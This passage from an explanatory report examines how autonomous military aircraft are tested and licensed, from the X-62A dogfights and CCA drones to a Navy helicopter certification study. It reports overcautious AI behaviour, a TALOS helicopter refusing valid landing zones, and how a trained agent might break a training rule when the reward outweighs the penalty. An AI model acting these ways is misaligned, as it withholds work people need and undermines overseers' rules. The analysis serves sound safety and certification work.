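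Most of that reduction comes from the error rates the designers ruled out beforehand. If they admit a third possibility, an error rate of 1 in 500, and treat all three as equally likely, the probability of the best case after the same 300 trials is 62%. An official who relies on such an analysis has to ask what evidence, other than the trials, made the designers so sure.

The developer's record can provide evidence, but it is usually short. Under a simple model in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if a developer's last five systems all met their targets, the next one has a six-in-seven chance of doing so, and even this assumes that it resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record combined with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either does alone, though not dramatically more.

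A fast computer could simulate all seven million tracks, far more than any air force could fly, and nearly eliminate the statistical uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test rig is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the simulated radar leaves out whatever causes the real errors, a billion clean runs would not reduce that chance. A few hundred live trials that check the simulator may therefore be more useful than another million simulated ones.

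Learned software also needs tests on inputs unlike those it learned from (*out-of-distribution* inputs). Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and patches that hid part of the scene, each at ten strengths, and then tested whether five image-recognition networks could identify what they showed. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, but the details were less predictable. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area, and a network that handled noise well could do badly on pictures that were too bright.

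Testers could treat the interceptor the same way. They could take recordings of friendly aircraft, then remove radar returns, delay transponder replies or add false tracks, a little more each time. They would learn how quickly its decisions deteriorate and which kinds of damage matter most. To learn its error rate in war, Lohn notes, someone would also have to estimate how often the real world will produce inputs at each degree of strangeness. Lohn's results are also weak evidence that the interceptor would decline gradually, because they come from five photograph classifiers from before 2020, and the interceptor uses a different network to read radar tracks.

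Software that recognises an unfamiliar input could refuse to fire and call an operator. Lohn considers this valuable for systems with a safe state to fall back on, but many military systems have none. Holding fire is safe if the unfamiliar track is an airliner, but if it is a missile, people on the base may die while the operator decides.

Commanders can also give the interceptor fewer chances to err, without new software. If they allow automatic fire only when the airspace is closed to friendly traffic, non-hostile tracks might fall from 10,000 a month to 100. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of wrong engagements drops from ten a month to one every ten months. But the remaining tracks will be unusual ones, such as lost airliners and damaged aircraft returning early, and the interceptor may well err on these more often.

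Requiring a second, separately designed program to agree before the interceptor fires may help less than the programs' individual error rates suggest. If each program errs on 1 track in 100 and their errors are independent, both err on only 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 separately written versions of one program. Across a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A silent, damaged aircraft diving towards the base would be difficult for any program or human crew.

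### People as the benchmark

If people also make mistakes on such tracks, perhaps the interceptor only has to make fewer. Driverless cars are the best-documented test of this standard. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. By the company's count, the cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had.

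A difference this large shows up after relatively few miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* was the first study of its kind to draw statistical conclusions about the more serious crashes, and it needed only 56.7 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% and 68% reductions are compatible because they cover crashes of different severity.

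This is strong evidence that a system built on learned software can beat people at a dangerous task, and that statistics can prove it. It is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's doubt that anyone could prove this by test-driving before release, because Waymo gathered its evidence largely by running a taxi service. Waymo also kept updating the software, so its figures describe a series of programs rather than one fixed version. The figures also cover limited conditions. Analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

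The result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. Waymo's benchmark is everyone who drives on similar roads in the same areas, including drunk and tired drivers. Waymo accepts that comparing its cars with taxi drivers or fully attentive drivers would be informative, but nobody has reliable crash and mileage figures for them. The benchmark also varies by place and over time. It is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so using one city's figure in the other would distort the result about fourfold. American road deaths per mile fell by 37% between 1994 and 2013, which Kalra and Paddock attribute mainly to better vehicles.

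An air force that wanted a human benchmark for its interceptor would have far less data than exists for driving. Police record millions of crashes, whereas wrongful engagements are few and each has unusual circumstances. The air force could create a benchmark by showing crews the same recorded tracks as the interceptor. If crews err on about 1 in 1,000 tracks, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 96 errors, and so about 96,000 tracks, to estimate their error rate to within 20%. Showing that an interceptor is 20% better than the crews would take about 124,000 more tracks, even if the crews' error rate were known exactly. Crews who know they are in an experiment may also behave differently from crews at the end of a long, quiet watch.

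A system can also do better than people in some conditions and worse in others. In results Lohn cites, Deep Speech 2, an older speech-recognition system, made fewer mistakes than people on clearly read news text, but with real background noise it got 22% of words wrong, compared with 12% for people. An interceptor with the same pattern would outperform crews on quiet days but do worse than them during an attack. To rule that out, testers would have to compare the interceptor with crews in each condition, which multiplies the number of trials again.

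A machine can also make more errors than a human crew despite having a lower error rate, because it may make many more decisions. Suppose 10,000 non-hostile tracks appear each month, and a crew can assess only 500 of them and errs on 1 in 1,000. The crew will make about one mistake every two months. An interceptor that has half the crew's error rate but assesses all 10,000 tracks will make about five mistakes every month.

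## AI-flown fighters: from the X-62A to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The interceptor in the worked example had a known number of trials and errors, but real combat aircraft programmes seldom publish either figure. One of the fuller public records covers a line of AI-flown American jets: the X-62A, which flew mock dogfights in 2023; ordinary F-16s, which followed in July 2026; and two uncrewed fighters that the US Air Force is now buying. In these tests the software has decided how to fly, while people have decided when it takes control and, as far as the public record shows, what the aircraft may shoot at.

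### The X-62A dogfights

The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, from a Cessna to a Boeing 747. Prince's *The AI Test Force* describes how the school and its partners added a layer, which they call an "autonomy sandbox", that let experimental software fly the jet. One partner was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) used dogfighting as its test problem.

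The software consisted of AI agents, learned programs that take in the state of the fight and issue flying commands. Developers trained them in simulation. In *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development*, Eddins quotes Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force test chief, as saying that engineers give the software initial data, guardrails and an objective, and the software then repeatedly rewrites parts of itself to do better at the objective. In a dogfight, the objective is roughly to get behind the other aircraft and stay there.

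For a long time the Air Force kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) attributes this to high risk and a lack of independent control. The X-62A addressed the lack of independent control by carrying safety pilots, who could disengage the AI with a switch that worked independently of it. The aircraft's own limits were another safeguard. Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, told Prince that these limits let his staff fly immature software that might perform badly without really putting the crew or the jet at risk.

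The school increased the danger in steps. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that speed is their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. A safety pilot who waited to see whether the agent would turn away would have had almost no time to act, so the limits and the earlier flights probably did more than the switch to keep these passes safe.

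In less than a year, the teams went from installing the first agents to flying the first dogfights within visual range between an AI and a human. In that time they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. Kohler's account does not give the number of dogfights, who won them, how often an agent broke a rule, or how often the safety pilots took over at other times.

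These figures show that the test method worked, but they are little help in estimating how often the agents would fail. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with one fixed program, the absence of takeovers would rule out only takeover rates above about 13% per flight, by the formula used for the interceptor. In fact, not all the flights were dogfights, and the teams changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight. The teams were not trying to certify anything, however. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was just "the problem to solve" so that testing of AI in the air could begin.

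### Holding software to a pilot's rules

Eddins writes that the school used the X-62A to train algorithms "to the same standard every human pilot must meet". That claim seems too strong if read literally, because nobody put the agents through anything like the years of qualification a Navy helicopter commander completes.

Valpiani's explanation is narrower. Human fighter pilots must follow training rules and expectations of conduct when they practise combat. His staff worked with DARPA and other developers to build the same rules into the agents in simulation, then checked in flight that the agents still followed them. The standard therefore concerned an agent's conduct and did not measure how well it fought.

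Suppose a training rule forbids a jet to come within a set distance of its opponent. Developers can train the agent to follow the rule by deducting points whenever it gets too close. The agent then learns to keep its distance nearly always, but it may still break the rule occasionally if a kill earns enough points to outweigh the penalty. Developers can also put the limit outside the agent, in a run-time monitor or the aircraft's flight controls, which will block any command that would break the rule, whatever the agent has learned. The difference matters to anyone who has to approve the aircraft, but public accounts do not specify which method the ACE teams used for each rule.

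It makes sense to hold machines to the same training rules as human pilots, because testers can check a distance or an altitude against the flight recording without knowing why the agent did what it did. A student pilot's discipline will probably carry over to other situations, but when an agent respects the minimum distance, testers can conclude only that it does so in fights like the ones it flew. Valpiani acknowledged this problem, telling Prince that one can ask a learned program to do the same thing twice and possibly get "two completely different outcomes".

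He also explained why the Air Force puts up with it. An expert can write the few rules that cruise control needs. Air combat is more like driving through central New York, where nobody could easily write enough rules to handle the jaywalkers and stray bicycles.

The X-62A always had people aboard, but on 25 July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory had AI agents fly an XQ-58A Valkyrie, a low-cost uncrewed jet, for three hours over a test range in Florida. Eddins reports that the flight demonstrated a multilayer safety framework and that an agent solved a human-set "challenge problem" relevant to air tactics.

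### F-16s from the fleet

The next programme, Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM), put agents into ordinary fighters. Engineers fitted a handful of F-16s with a kit that connects AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The flights are part of a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), in which DARPA has invested more than $132 million.

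According to Aerospace America, a test pilot took off, handed control to the AI, and took it back to land. The pilot can move between human and AI control with a switch. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded one of the test squadrons, told Eddins that a VENOM aircraft would never fly by itself.

The important change from the X-62A is in what the agent knows.

| | X-62A agents in ACE | Agents on the VENOM F-16s |
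|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | One specially modified test jet | Fleet F-16s with an added kit |
| Opponent's position | Always known to the agent | The agent must find it with radar and other sensors |
| Sensor data | Simulated | Live, from the same sensors as the rest of the fleet |
| Opponents | One crewed F-16 within visual range | Planned: one, then two, then four, at growing distances |
| People aboard | Safety pilots who could disengage the AI | A pilot who takes off, lands and can switch the AI off |

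Valpiani, by then a brigadier general running DARPA's AIR program, told Aerospace America that the X-62A agents had "perfect" information. This gave them a large advantage over a pilot in a real dogfight, who can lose sight of the other aircraft, misjudge its speed or have to look into the sun. The 2023 flights showed that software can fly a turning fight safely when it does not have to find and track the other aircraft itself.

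The AIR plan resembles a fighter pilot's syllabus. Once the agents have shown they can handle basic flying, they will practise dogfights, then fight one opponent at longer and longer range. They will then fight two against two, which requires each agent to communicate with its wingman, stay out of the wingman's way, and sort out who attacks what. The last stage is four against four. Valpiani said a new human pilot takes perhaps one or two years to become proficient at that. The agents will also face electronic warfare at some point. Their weapons will be simulated.

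AI may get through the early stages quickly. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems "routinely" flew mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Beyond visual range, the opponent is a radar contact that may be false, jammed or friendly. The two American pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 had no trouble locating the helicopters on radar, but they did not know whose they were.

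Captain Blake Morgan, an engineer on VENOM, told Eddins that AIR would train the software "to figure out where the adversary is located" with the aircraft's own sensors. This task suits a training fight, where everyone knows in advance that the other aircraft is the adversary. In war, an agent would first have to establish that an adversary is present. The published outline of the planned stages does not mention unidentified or neutral aircraft, though the stages might include them.

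There will be too few live flights to settle these questions statistically. A four-against-four fight may need eight aircraft in the air, and VENOM has only a few F-16s. Even a hundred such fights without a serious error would only rule out error rates above about 3% per fight, and only if the agents stayed the same throughout, whereas the programme intends to change them. Most of the data will have to come from the thousands of hours the agents have spent in simulation. Live flights will still be useful, mainly for showing how far the simulation can be trusted. The X-62A flights could not show this for radar, because their sensor data was also simulated.

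Valpiani called the coming flights "kind of the final step in proving out the technology". He was more cautious in DARPA's announcement, saying that many hard questions remain about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern war. When the programme ends, DARPA plans to pass its combat agents on to the Air Force's uncrewed fighters.

### The uncrewed fighters and their two layers of software

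Those fighters are the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which have no cockpit and will fly beside crewed fighters, taking direction from them. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. The YFQ-44A's first flight was already semi-autonomous. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously* explains that this means no operator was flying it with a stick and throttle.

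The jets run two separate sets of software. The *flight software*, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. The *mission software* is what people usually mean by the AI pilot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), a human operator gives basic directions, the mission software turns them into specific manoeuvres, and the flight software carries out those manoeuvres.

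When a fighter pilot tells a drone to patrol a block of sky, the mission software works out the route and decides when to turn. The flight software moves the control surfaces and keeps the turn from overstressing the wings. When Search overrode a YFQ-42A that had turned the wrong way, the fault was presumably in the mission software, since the jet flew the turn properly.

The separation lets different companies write the two layers. In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew its first semi-autonomous mission with software from Collins Aerospace, connected through a government-standard interface, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that the YFQ-44A switched between two mission programs in flight, Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind. After one program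 completed its tests, the jet switched to the other before landing. Shield AI had also worked on ACE.

Separating the mission software from the flight software helps with certification. Engineers can clear the airframe and flight software much as they would on any aircraft, then replace the mission software without repeating all of that work. The flight software can block a dangerous command from the mission software if it can measure the danger, as with too tight a turn, but it cannot block a turn towards the wrong target.

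The saving is smaller than it looks because testers must check each combination of aircraft and mission program, and check it again when either layer changes. Two aircraft and three programs make six combinations, and a program that behaves well on one jet may not on another that turns more slowly or has a different radar. A standard interface guarantees that the two layers can exchange commands, but the mission software may still contain wrong assumptions about what the aircraft can do.

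The word "semi-autonomous" is ambiguous here as well, because it refers to how the jet flies in announcements about the CCAs but to who selects the target in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Air Force does not let the software select targets or release weapons, so a CCA is at present semi-autonomous in both senses and would not need the senior review under the 2023 text. If someone gave the mission software authority to choose what to attack, the CCA would no longer be semi-autonomous under the directive, but it could fly exactly as it does today and announcements could still call it semi-autonomous.

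### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics paused flight tests the same day (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026).

The Air Force and the company investigated the crash together and traced it to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The published findings do not implicate the mission software.

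In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), company president David Alexander says the YFQ-42A needed a new kind of autopilot. The company's standard one had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on drones that stay up for many hours and do not manoeuvre hard. A fighter has to make violent turns without damaging itself. The new autopilot uses *non-linear inversion*, a method in which software works backwards from the motion it wants to the control movements that will produce it, using a mathematical model of the aircraft. The model needs the correct weight and balance. If it treats the nose as lighter than it is, the software will move the tail too little to lift it. Such an error is especially dangerous just after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and close to the ground.

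"The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," Alexander said. The new autopilot had made only about 43 flights by the time he spoke. Even if none had ended in an accident, they would have ruled out only crash rates above about 7% per flight. The old autopilot's 700,000 sorties were no help in estimating the new one's crash rate, because they came from a different program doing a different job, though a buyer might easily have been reassured by them.

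Flights resumed after about six weeks. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) lists the steps that came first: a joint review, identification of a cause, a software change, and a "stringent evaluation" after which technical authorities endorsed the change. Defense One (2026) reports that ground tests continued during the pause. The company's announcement does not explain how the miscalculation arose, why earlier checks missed it, or how many trials the corrected software had to pass. Outsiders can therefore see that a procedure existed and ended in approval, but they can't judge how demanding the procedure was.

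This is close to how errors would be handled under the proposal to treat machine errors like human ones. Investigators found a cause, engineers corrected it, and the YFQ-42A resumed flying. One pilot's mistake would not have grounded a squadron, but every YFQ-42A potentially had this fault, so all of them had to stop flying. The YFQ-44A, a different company's design, kept flying, so the decision to fund two designs proved useful. Having two designs would not help if both ran the same mission software and the fault were in that software.

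Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversaw the Air Force's fighter purchases, saw the episode as a kind of success, an example of "failing forward". In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, he argued that it justified accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. He has a point, since a crash in the desert with nobody aboard means lost money and some weeks of delay, while the same fault in wartime could have made a mission fail. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, who commanded a flight test squadron, told Prince more generally that doing no testing would pass all the risk to the people who fight, but testing forever would mean never delivering anything.

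But the argument works best for faults that wreck aircraft. A crash is obvious, and it leaves debris and data for investigators. If the mission software misidentifies a friendly jet as an enemy in a simulated engagement, there is no crash to reveal the error. The programme will learn nothing from such failures unless someone compares the software's output with what was really there in every engagement.

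### Missiles, exercises and an F-22

In the week of the crash, the Air Force was running an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Airmen from its Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers and test pilots, flew the jets. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) presents this as a new approach in which operators experiment early and help shape tactics. An executive quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* was pleased that the unit could operate and maintain the aircraft "with minimal testing".

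That exercise focused mostly on deploying and sustaining the drones. In July the unit practised at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, with an emphasis on operating from scattered bases. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) adds that the drones flew with crewed aircraft in the local airspace and went through simulated scenarios. Having ordinary airmen use a system early is a good way to find confusing procedures or panels that are hard to open, but it reveals less about what the mission software would do in combat.

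In July a YFQ-44A fired a missile from under its wings, and in November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, from a bay inside its body. Both shots were over the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both used a digital target, one that existed only as data. Earlier in the year the Air Force had flown with inert missiles that stayed attached.

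A shot like this tests a good deal of engineering. The YFQ-42A had to open its bay doors in flight, release the missile cleanly, and stay steady as its weight and balance suddenly changed, which had been a concern since April. The shot tested almost nothing about recognition, because testers supplied the correct target and there was no airliner for the system to mistake for a bomber. DefenseScoop does not identify who gave the order to fire, but it was presumably a person, since the Air Force does not allow software to release weapons.

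In the autumn the drones began to work more closely with crewed fighters. By September the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s, but *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) noted that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teaming. A month later, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that an F-22 had taken tactical control of a YFQ-44A in flight. The F-22's side gave the directions, and the drone's software presumably worked out how to fly them. An F-22 has only one seat, so the drone will be a burden in a fight if the pilot must spell out every turn. But if the pilot gives only a broad task, the software will be making more of the decisions than the word "control" suggests.

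The largest test so far is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida in December 2026. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described it in advance as a completely new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A were to fly with fourth- and fifth-generation fighters, roughly the generations of the F-16 and F-22, according to *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four CCAs are taking part in these evaluations. The Air Force would not discuss its test plans or the outcomes it wanted, and promised only "limited details" afterwards.

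It is reasonable to keep tactics secret, but a programme that never announces what would count as failure can call almost any outcome a success. The officials who approve the aircraft presumably know the criteria, but the public will have to trust them when they say the aircraft passed.

### How near this is to independent combat

The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June, before it had these results. The YFQ-42A had returned to flight a month earlier, and neither type had yet fired a missile. At the time, the Air Force aimed to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that by September the plan was for at least 500 by 2032.

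Buying early is more defensible here than it was for the Patriot, because much of the remaining uncertainty is in the mission software, which the Air Force can replace on jets it already owns. But once it has hundreds of aircraft, officials will be tempted to approve whatever mission software is ready, and to treat thousands of safe flights as evidence that the software makes good decisions.

The evidence that AI can fly combat aircraft is strong. It has flown several types, including one in close dogfights against a human pilot. The remaining doubts about independent combat mainly concern recognition, much more than flying skill. No publicly described test has required the software to decide whether an unknown aircraft was hostile, let alone when a friendly aircraft's transponder had failed or carried the wrong code, as happened in 1994 and 2003. Emerald Flag does put the drones among many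 friendly aircraft, but it would be a much better test if one of those aircraft switched off its transponder without warning.

Another gap is that the public accounts of the CCA tests do not describe what the aircraft would do in a fight if it lost its radio link. During the X-62A and VENOM flights, a person could step in by reaching for a switch in the cockpit. On a CCA the person is somewhere else, and an enemy will try to jam the connection. Search could correct the YFQ-42A's wrong turn only because the link was working. Independence would be most useful after the link is lost, but a mistake would also be hardest to stop then.

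Some of this testing may have been done in secret, since air forces do not publicize how their aircraft cope with jamming. The same secrecy means that the 2026 announcements cannot support a claim that the aircraft are ready.

The AIR agents will have been tested in F-16s, with a pilot aboard and the F-16's radar, before they go into jets that have neither. Testers will have to find out how much of that record still applies. Someone will also have to decide whether the agents may choose targets or only fly towards those a person has chosen. If they may choose targets, the 2023 directive would require the senior officials to review the aircraft. The officials would need evidence of how well the agents recognise targets, which dogfights against a known opponent cannot provide.

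## Licensing a machine as one licenses a pilot

DARPA's combat agents will follow something like a pilot's training syllabus. Armed forces give newly trained pilots limited duties first and wider ones later. Some researchers would approve machines the same way, which means deciding how much of a human qualification still makes sense for software.

### Permission that widens with evidence

*Evidence-based licensure* is permission to operate that starts narrow and widens as evidence of dependable behaviour accumulates. Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) studied the idea for the US Air Force in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016). According to IDA's summary of their report, ordinary testing is not enough because a system that keeps learning may later respond differently to the same input, so nobody can test it comprehensively.

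*Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) describes a certifying authority that licenses a system only within limits that testing has identified. An uncrewed helicopter that carries supplies to troops and picks its own landing spots might first get a licence for daylight landings in mown fields, with a safety pilot aboard. After a few hundred good landings, the authority might allow landings on rough ground, then at night, and eventually without the pilot.

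A good record within a licence's limits is weak evidence about performance outside them. Three hundred clean landings in fields rule out a failure rate above about 1% there, but they show very little about landings on rooftops. Testers would still have to test the helicopter beyond those limits, under supervision, before the authority could extend the licence. Machines have an advantage over student pilots here, because fifty helicopters running identical software can gather a year's worth of one helicopter's experience in a week, and all of it counts towards the same licence.

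Tate would license some systems only in combination with particular people. A car licence does not cover motorcycles, and a car that is roadworthy on public roads is not necessarily fit for off-road military use. The US Navy already has a similar rule. Its carriers can land a jet automatically, but *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that pilots may normally use this mode only after a six-month deployment at sea. A newcomer might not recognise a bad approach in time to take over. Extending such rules to more complicated systems will be difficult because the Department of Defense's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are still immature, as the department acknowledges in its test guidebook.

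The most ambitious part of Tate's proposal is that testers should assess a system's reasons as well as its actions. An aircraft that hits a tree, like the hypothetical munition that attacked a crane truck, may have gone wrong at any stage from detecting the object to choosing a response. Tate argues that if testers can show that a system consistently acts for the right reasons, the authority can trust it in situations that nobody tested. This is hard to show for learned software, because records of its internal workings may not reveal its reasons. If testers can't establish those reasons, the licence should cover only the situations they tested.

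### Turning a pilot's checklist into a specification

Donald Costello, the naval officer who wrote the thesis and co-wrote the paper on Navy flight clearances, started from a single task: landing a large helicopter in an unprepared zone. He proposed eight steps, which Navy certification officials accepted as a possible route:

1. Define what a pilot must do, with help from certification officials, testers and the officers who qualify pilots, and write it as a specification.
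2. Set the envelope within which the software may choose for itself. At the edge, it must revert to predetermined behaviour.
3. Check that the specification meets the requirements.
4. Derive from it a set of rules that programmers can follow.
5. Simulate the software to find problems before flight.
6. Design the flight tests.
7. Carry out developmental and then operational tests.
8. Report the results in full.

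Navy pilots already use a checklist called SWEEP for this landing. It covers size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello turned it into eight yes-or-no checks. For one type of helicopter, the zone had to contain a clear circle 75 feet across, lie below 3,000 feet, and slope no more than five degrees front to back or two degrees side to side. There were also limits on wind, obstructions and engine power, and the helicopter needed a safe route in and another out. Only one of the 256 possible combinations of answers permits a landing. The software must keep checking during the approach and leave by the escape route if any answer changes.

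An empty football field on a calm day has many acceptable landing spots, and nobody can predict which one the software will pick. Officials would therefore certify what the helicopter will not do, without having to predict its exact behavior.

Costello put the rules into a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a logical proof. This can show that the rules never permit a landing when one of the answers is no, but not that the answers are right. "Is the zone clear of obstructions?" enters the proof as a yes or no, although pilots use most of their judgement in answering it. Four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots thought the rules sufficient, provided the assumptions behind them held.

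### Sandbags, tumbleweed and trees

For flight evidence, Costello analysed records of a modified UH-1 helicopter flown by TALOS, a program Aurora Flight Sciences had built for a Navy research office. TALOS was a separate design and did not perform every SWEEP check, so its flights tested the certification method more than they tested Costello's rules. An experienced test pilot was aboard on all 21 flights, ready to take over.

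Costello treated six TALOS flights in Virginia as developmental tests. The test team put equipment cases in the landing zones and drove a golf cart into one during an approach, and TALOS broke off as it should. TALOS made 33 landings, and the pilot never had to abort one for safety. Costello concluded that the system had met the terms of its contract and would have gone on to operational testing.

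The other 15 flights were in the California desert. The first five prepared the system for the new conditions, and the last ten supported a Marine exercise. TALOS made 46 landings there, including one in dust thick enough to blind a human crew. But on one flight the Marines marked the landing spot with sandbags, as is standard practice, and TALOS classed them as obstacles and chose another spot. Its rules also made it reject zones with low brush, where a pilot would have known that the rotor's downwash would blow tumbleweed away. The safety pilot had to land by hand to deliver water.

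A committee of flight-test experts found the system unsuitable for the mission. Senior officers who qualify pilots agreed unanimously that it could not be trusted with a pilot's decisions. None of its landing choices had been dangerous, and most of its mistakes came from too much caution, which in a cargo helicopter causes delays and sometimes leaves troops short of supplies. In a weapon, the same inability to interpret an unfamiliar object could just as easily lead to an attack.

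The helicopter's dangerous moments came outside the landings. In December 2017 it flew so close to some trees that the pilot took over, and the following month he had to take over again to keep it from flying into trees after take-off. The laser had detected the trees promptly, but the software needed several seconds to add them to its map and plan a way round. Engineers added a delay before departure, and the problem did not recur. The landing records for both flights show no problems because they covered only landings. Even for landings, a run of 79 without a safety abort rules out only abort rates above about 3.7%.

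### What an examiner takes for granted

A pilot would have understood the sandbags without the Marines explaining them, and no examiner would think to ask about them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting from the human licence and asking what it tests and what it takes for granted.

They propose other ways to test the qualities it does assess. Simulations can test physical skill, and scenarios that require the software to apply its knowledge can replace a written exam on procedures. Ethical priorities need testing too. For example, a drone that is about to crash should cross a forbidden boundary into empty land if staying inside it would mean falling on a town. Engineers can verify such priorities mathematically if they are written explicitly into the software. Otherwise, engineers have to stage the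 dilemma and observe what the software does.

The assumed qualities are harder to test, and Fisher and colleagues mostly raise them as questions. The table lists a possible test for each. The row on orders goes beyond their list, though they mention reading and a basic grasp of psychology.

| Quality | Why examiners can assume it in a pilot | A possible test for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | A pilot would notice that a wing had come off | Simulate damage that no sensor reports directly, and see whether the software still plans manoeuvres that need both wings |
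| Bodily competence | A pilot feels a strange vibration and knows that it is bad | Play recordings of failing engines that were not in the training data |
| Self-preservation | A pilot wants to survive the flight | Set up missions in which a crash would earn a high score, and see whether the software chooses it |
| Understanding of orders | A pilot knows roughly what the commander is trying to achieve | Give incomplete orders and local signals, and compare the result with what the sender wanted |

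Copying a human quality such as self-preservation into a machine may be a mistake. A machine that does not fear death has no need to shoot first at a vehicle that may be harmless. But fear also keeps pilots from flying too close to hillsides, so engineers have to make the machine cautious in some other way, such as with a penalty in training or a separate monitor.

Fisher and colleagues expect some of the human examination to become unnecessary, because software has no ego and does not take offence at criticism. They include aggression and impulsiveness among the traits that examiners could ignore. That seems too generous for an agent trained to win dogfights. It may take reckless risks if its training rewarded kills heavily enough, and examiners should look for that as carefully as they would in a young fighter pilot.

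### Why a pass means less

Passing every test that the Navy sets a helicopter commander would be weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a person. One reason, according to Fisher and colleagues, is that people have limited memories and so must reason about a subject to answer questions on it, whereas software can memorise the material without being able to apply it. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues more generally that an agent's trustworthiness depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, and that current evaluations focus too much on behaviour.

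Examinations also work for humans because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can land a helicopter in a dust storm can also recognise a sandbag, so the examiner doesn't need to test for that. TALOS coped with the dust but failed to recognise the sandbags, so an examiner who took success at the harder task as evidence of general competence would have been misled.

Developers can also keep submitting versions until one passes. If a board wrongly passes 5% of unfit candidates, and a developer submits 20 unfit versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The armed forces would then install that version in every aircraft. To prevent this, the board would have to limit the number of attempts and keep its questions secret. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar safeguard for civilian software, in which an outside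 body would run private evaluations of an agent before issuing an "autonomy certificate". But that certificate would show only that the agent acts with no more than a stated degree of independence, not that it is safe.

### Operator or software?

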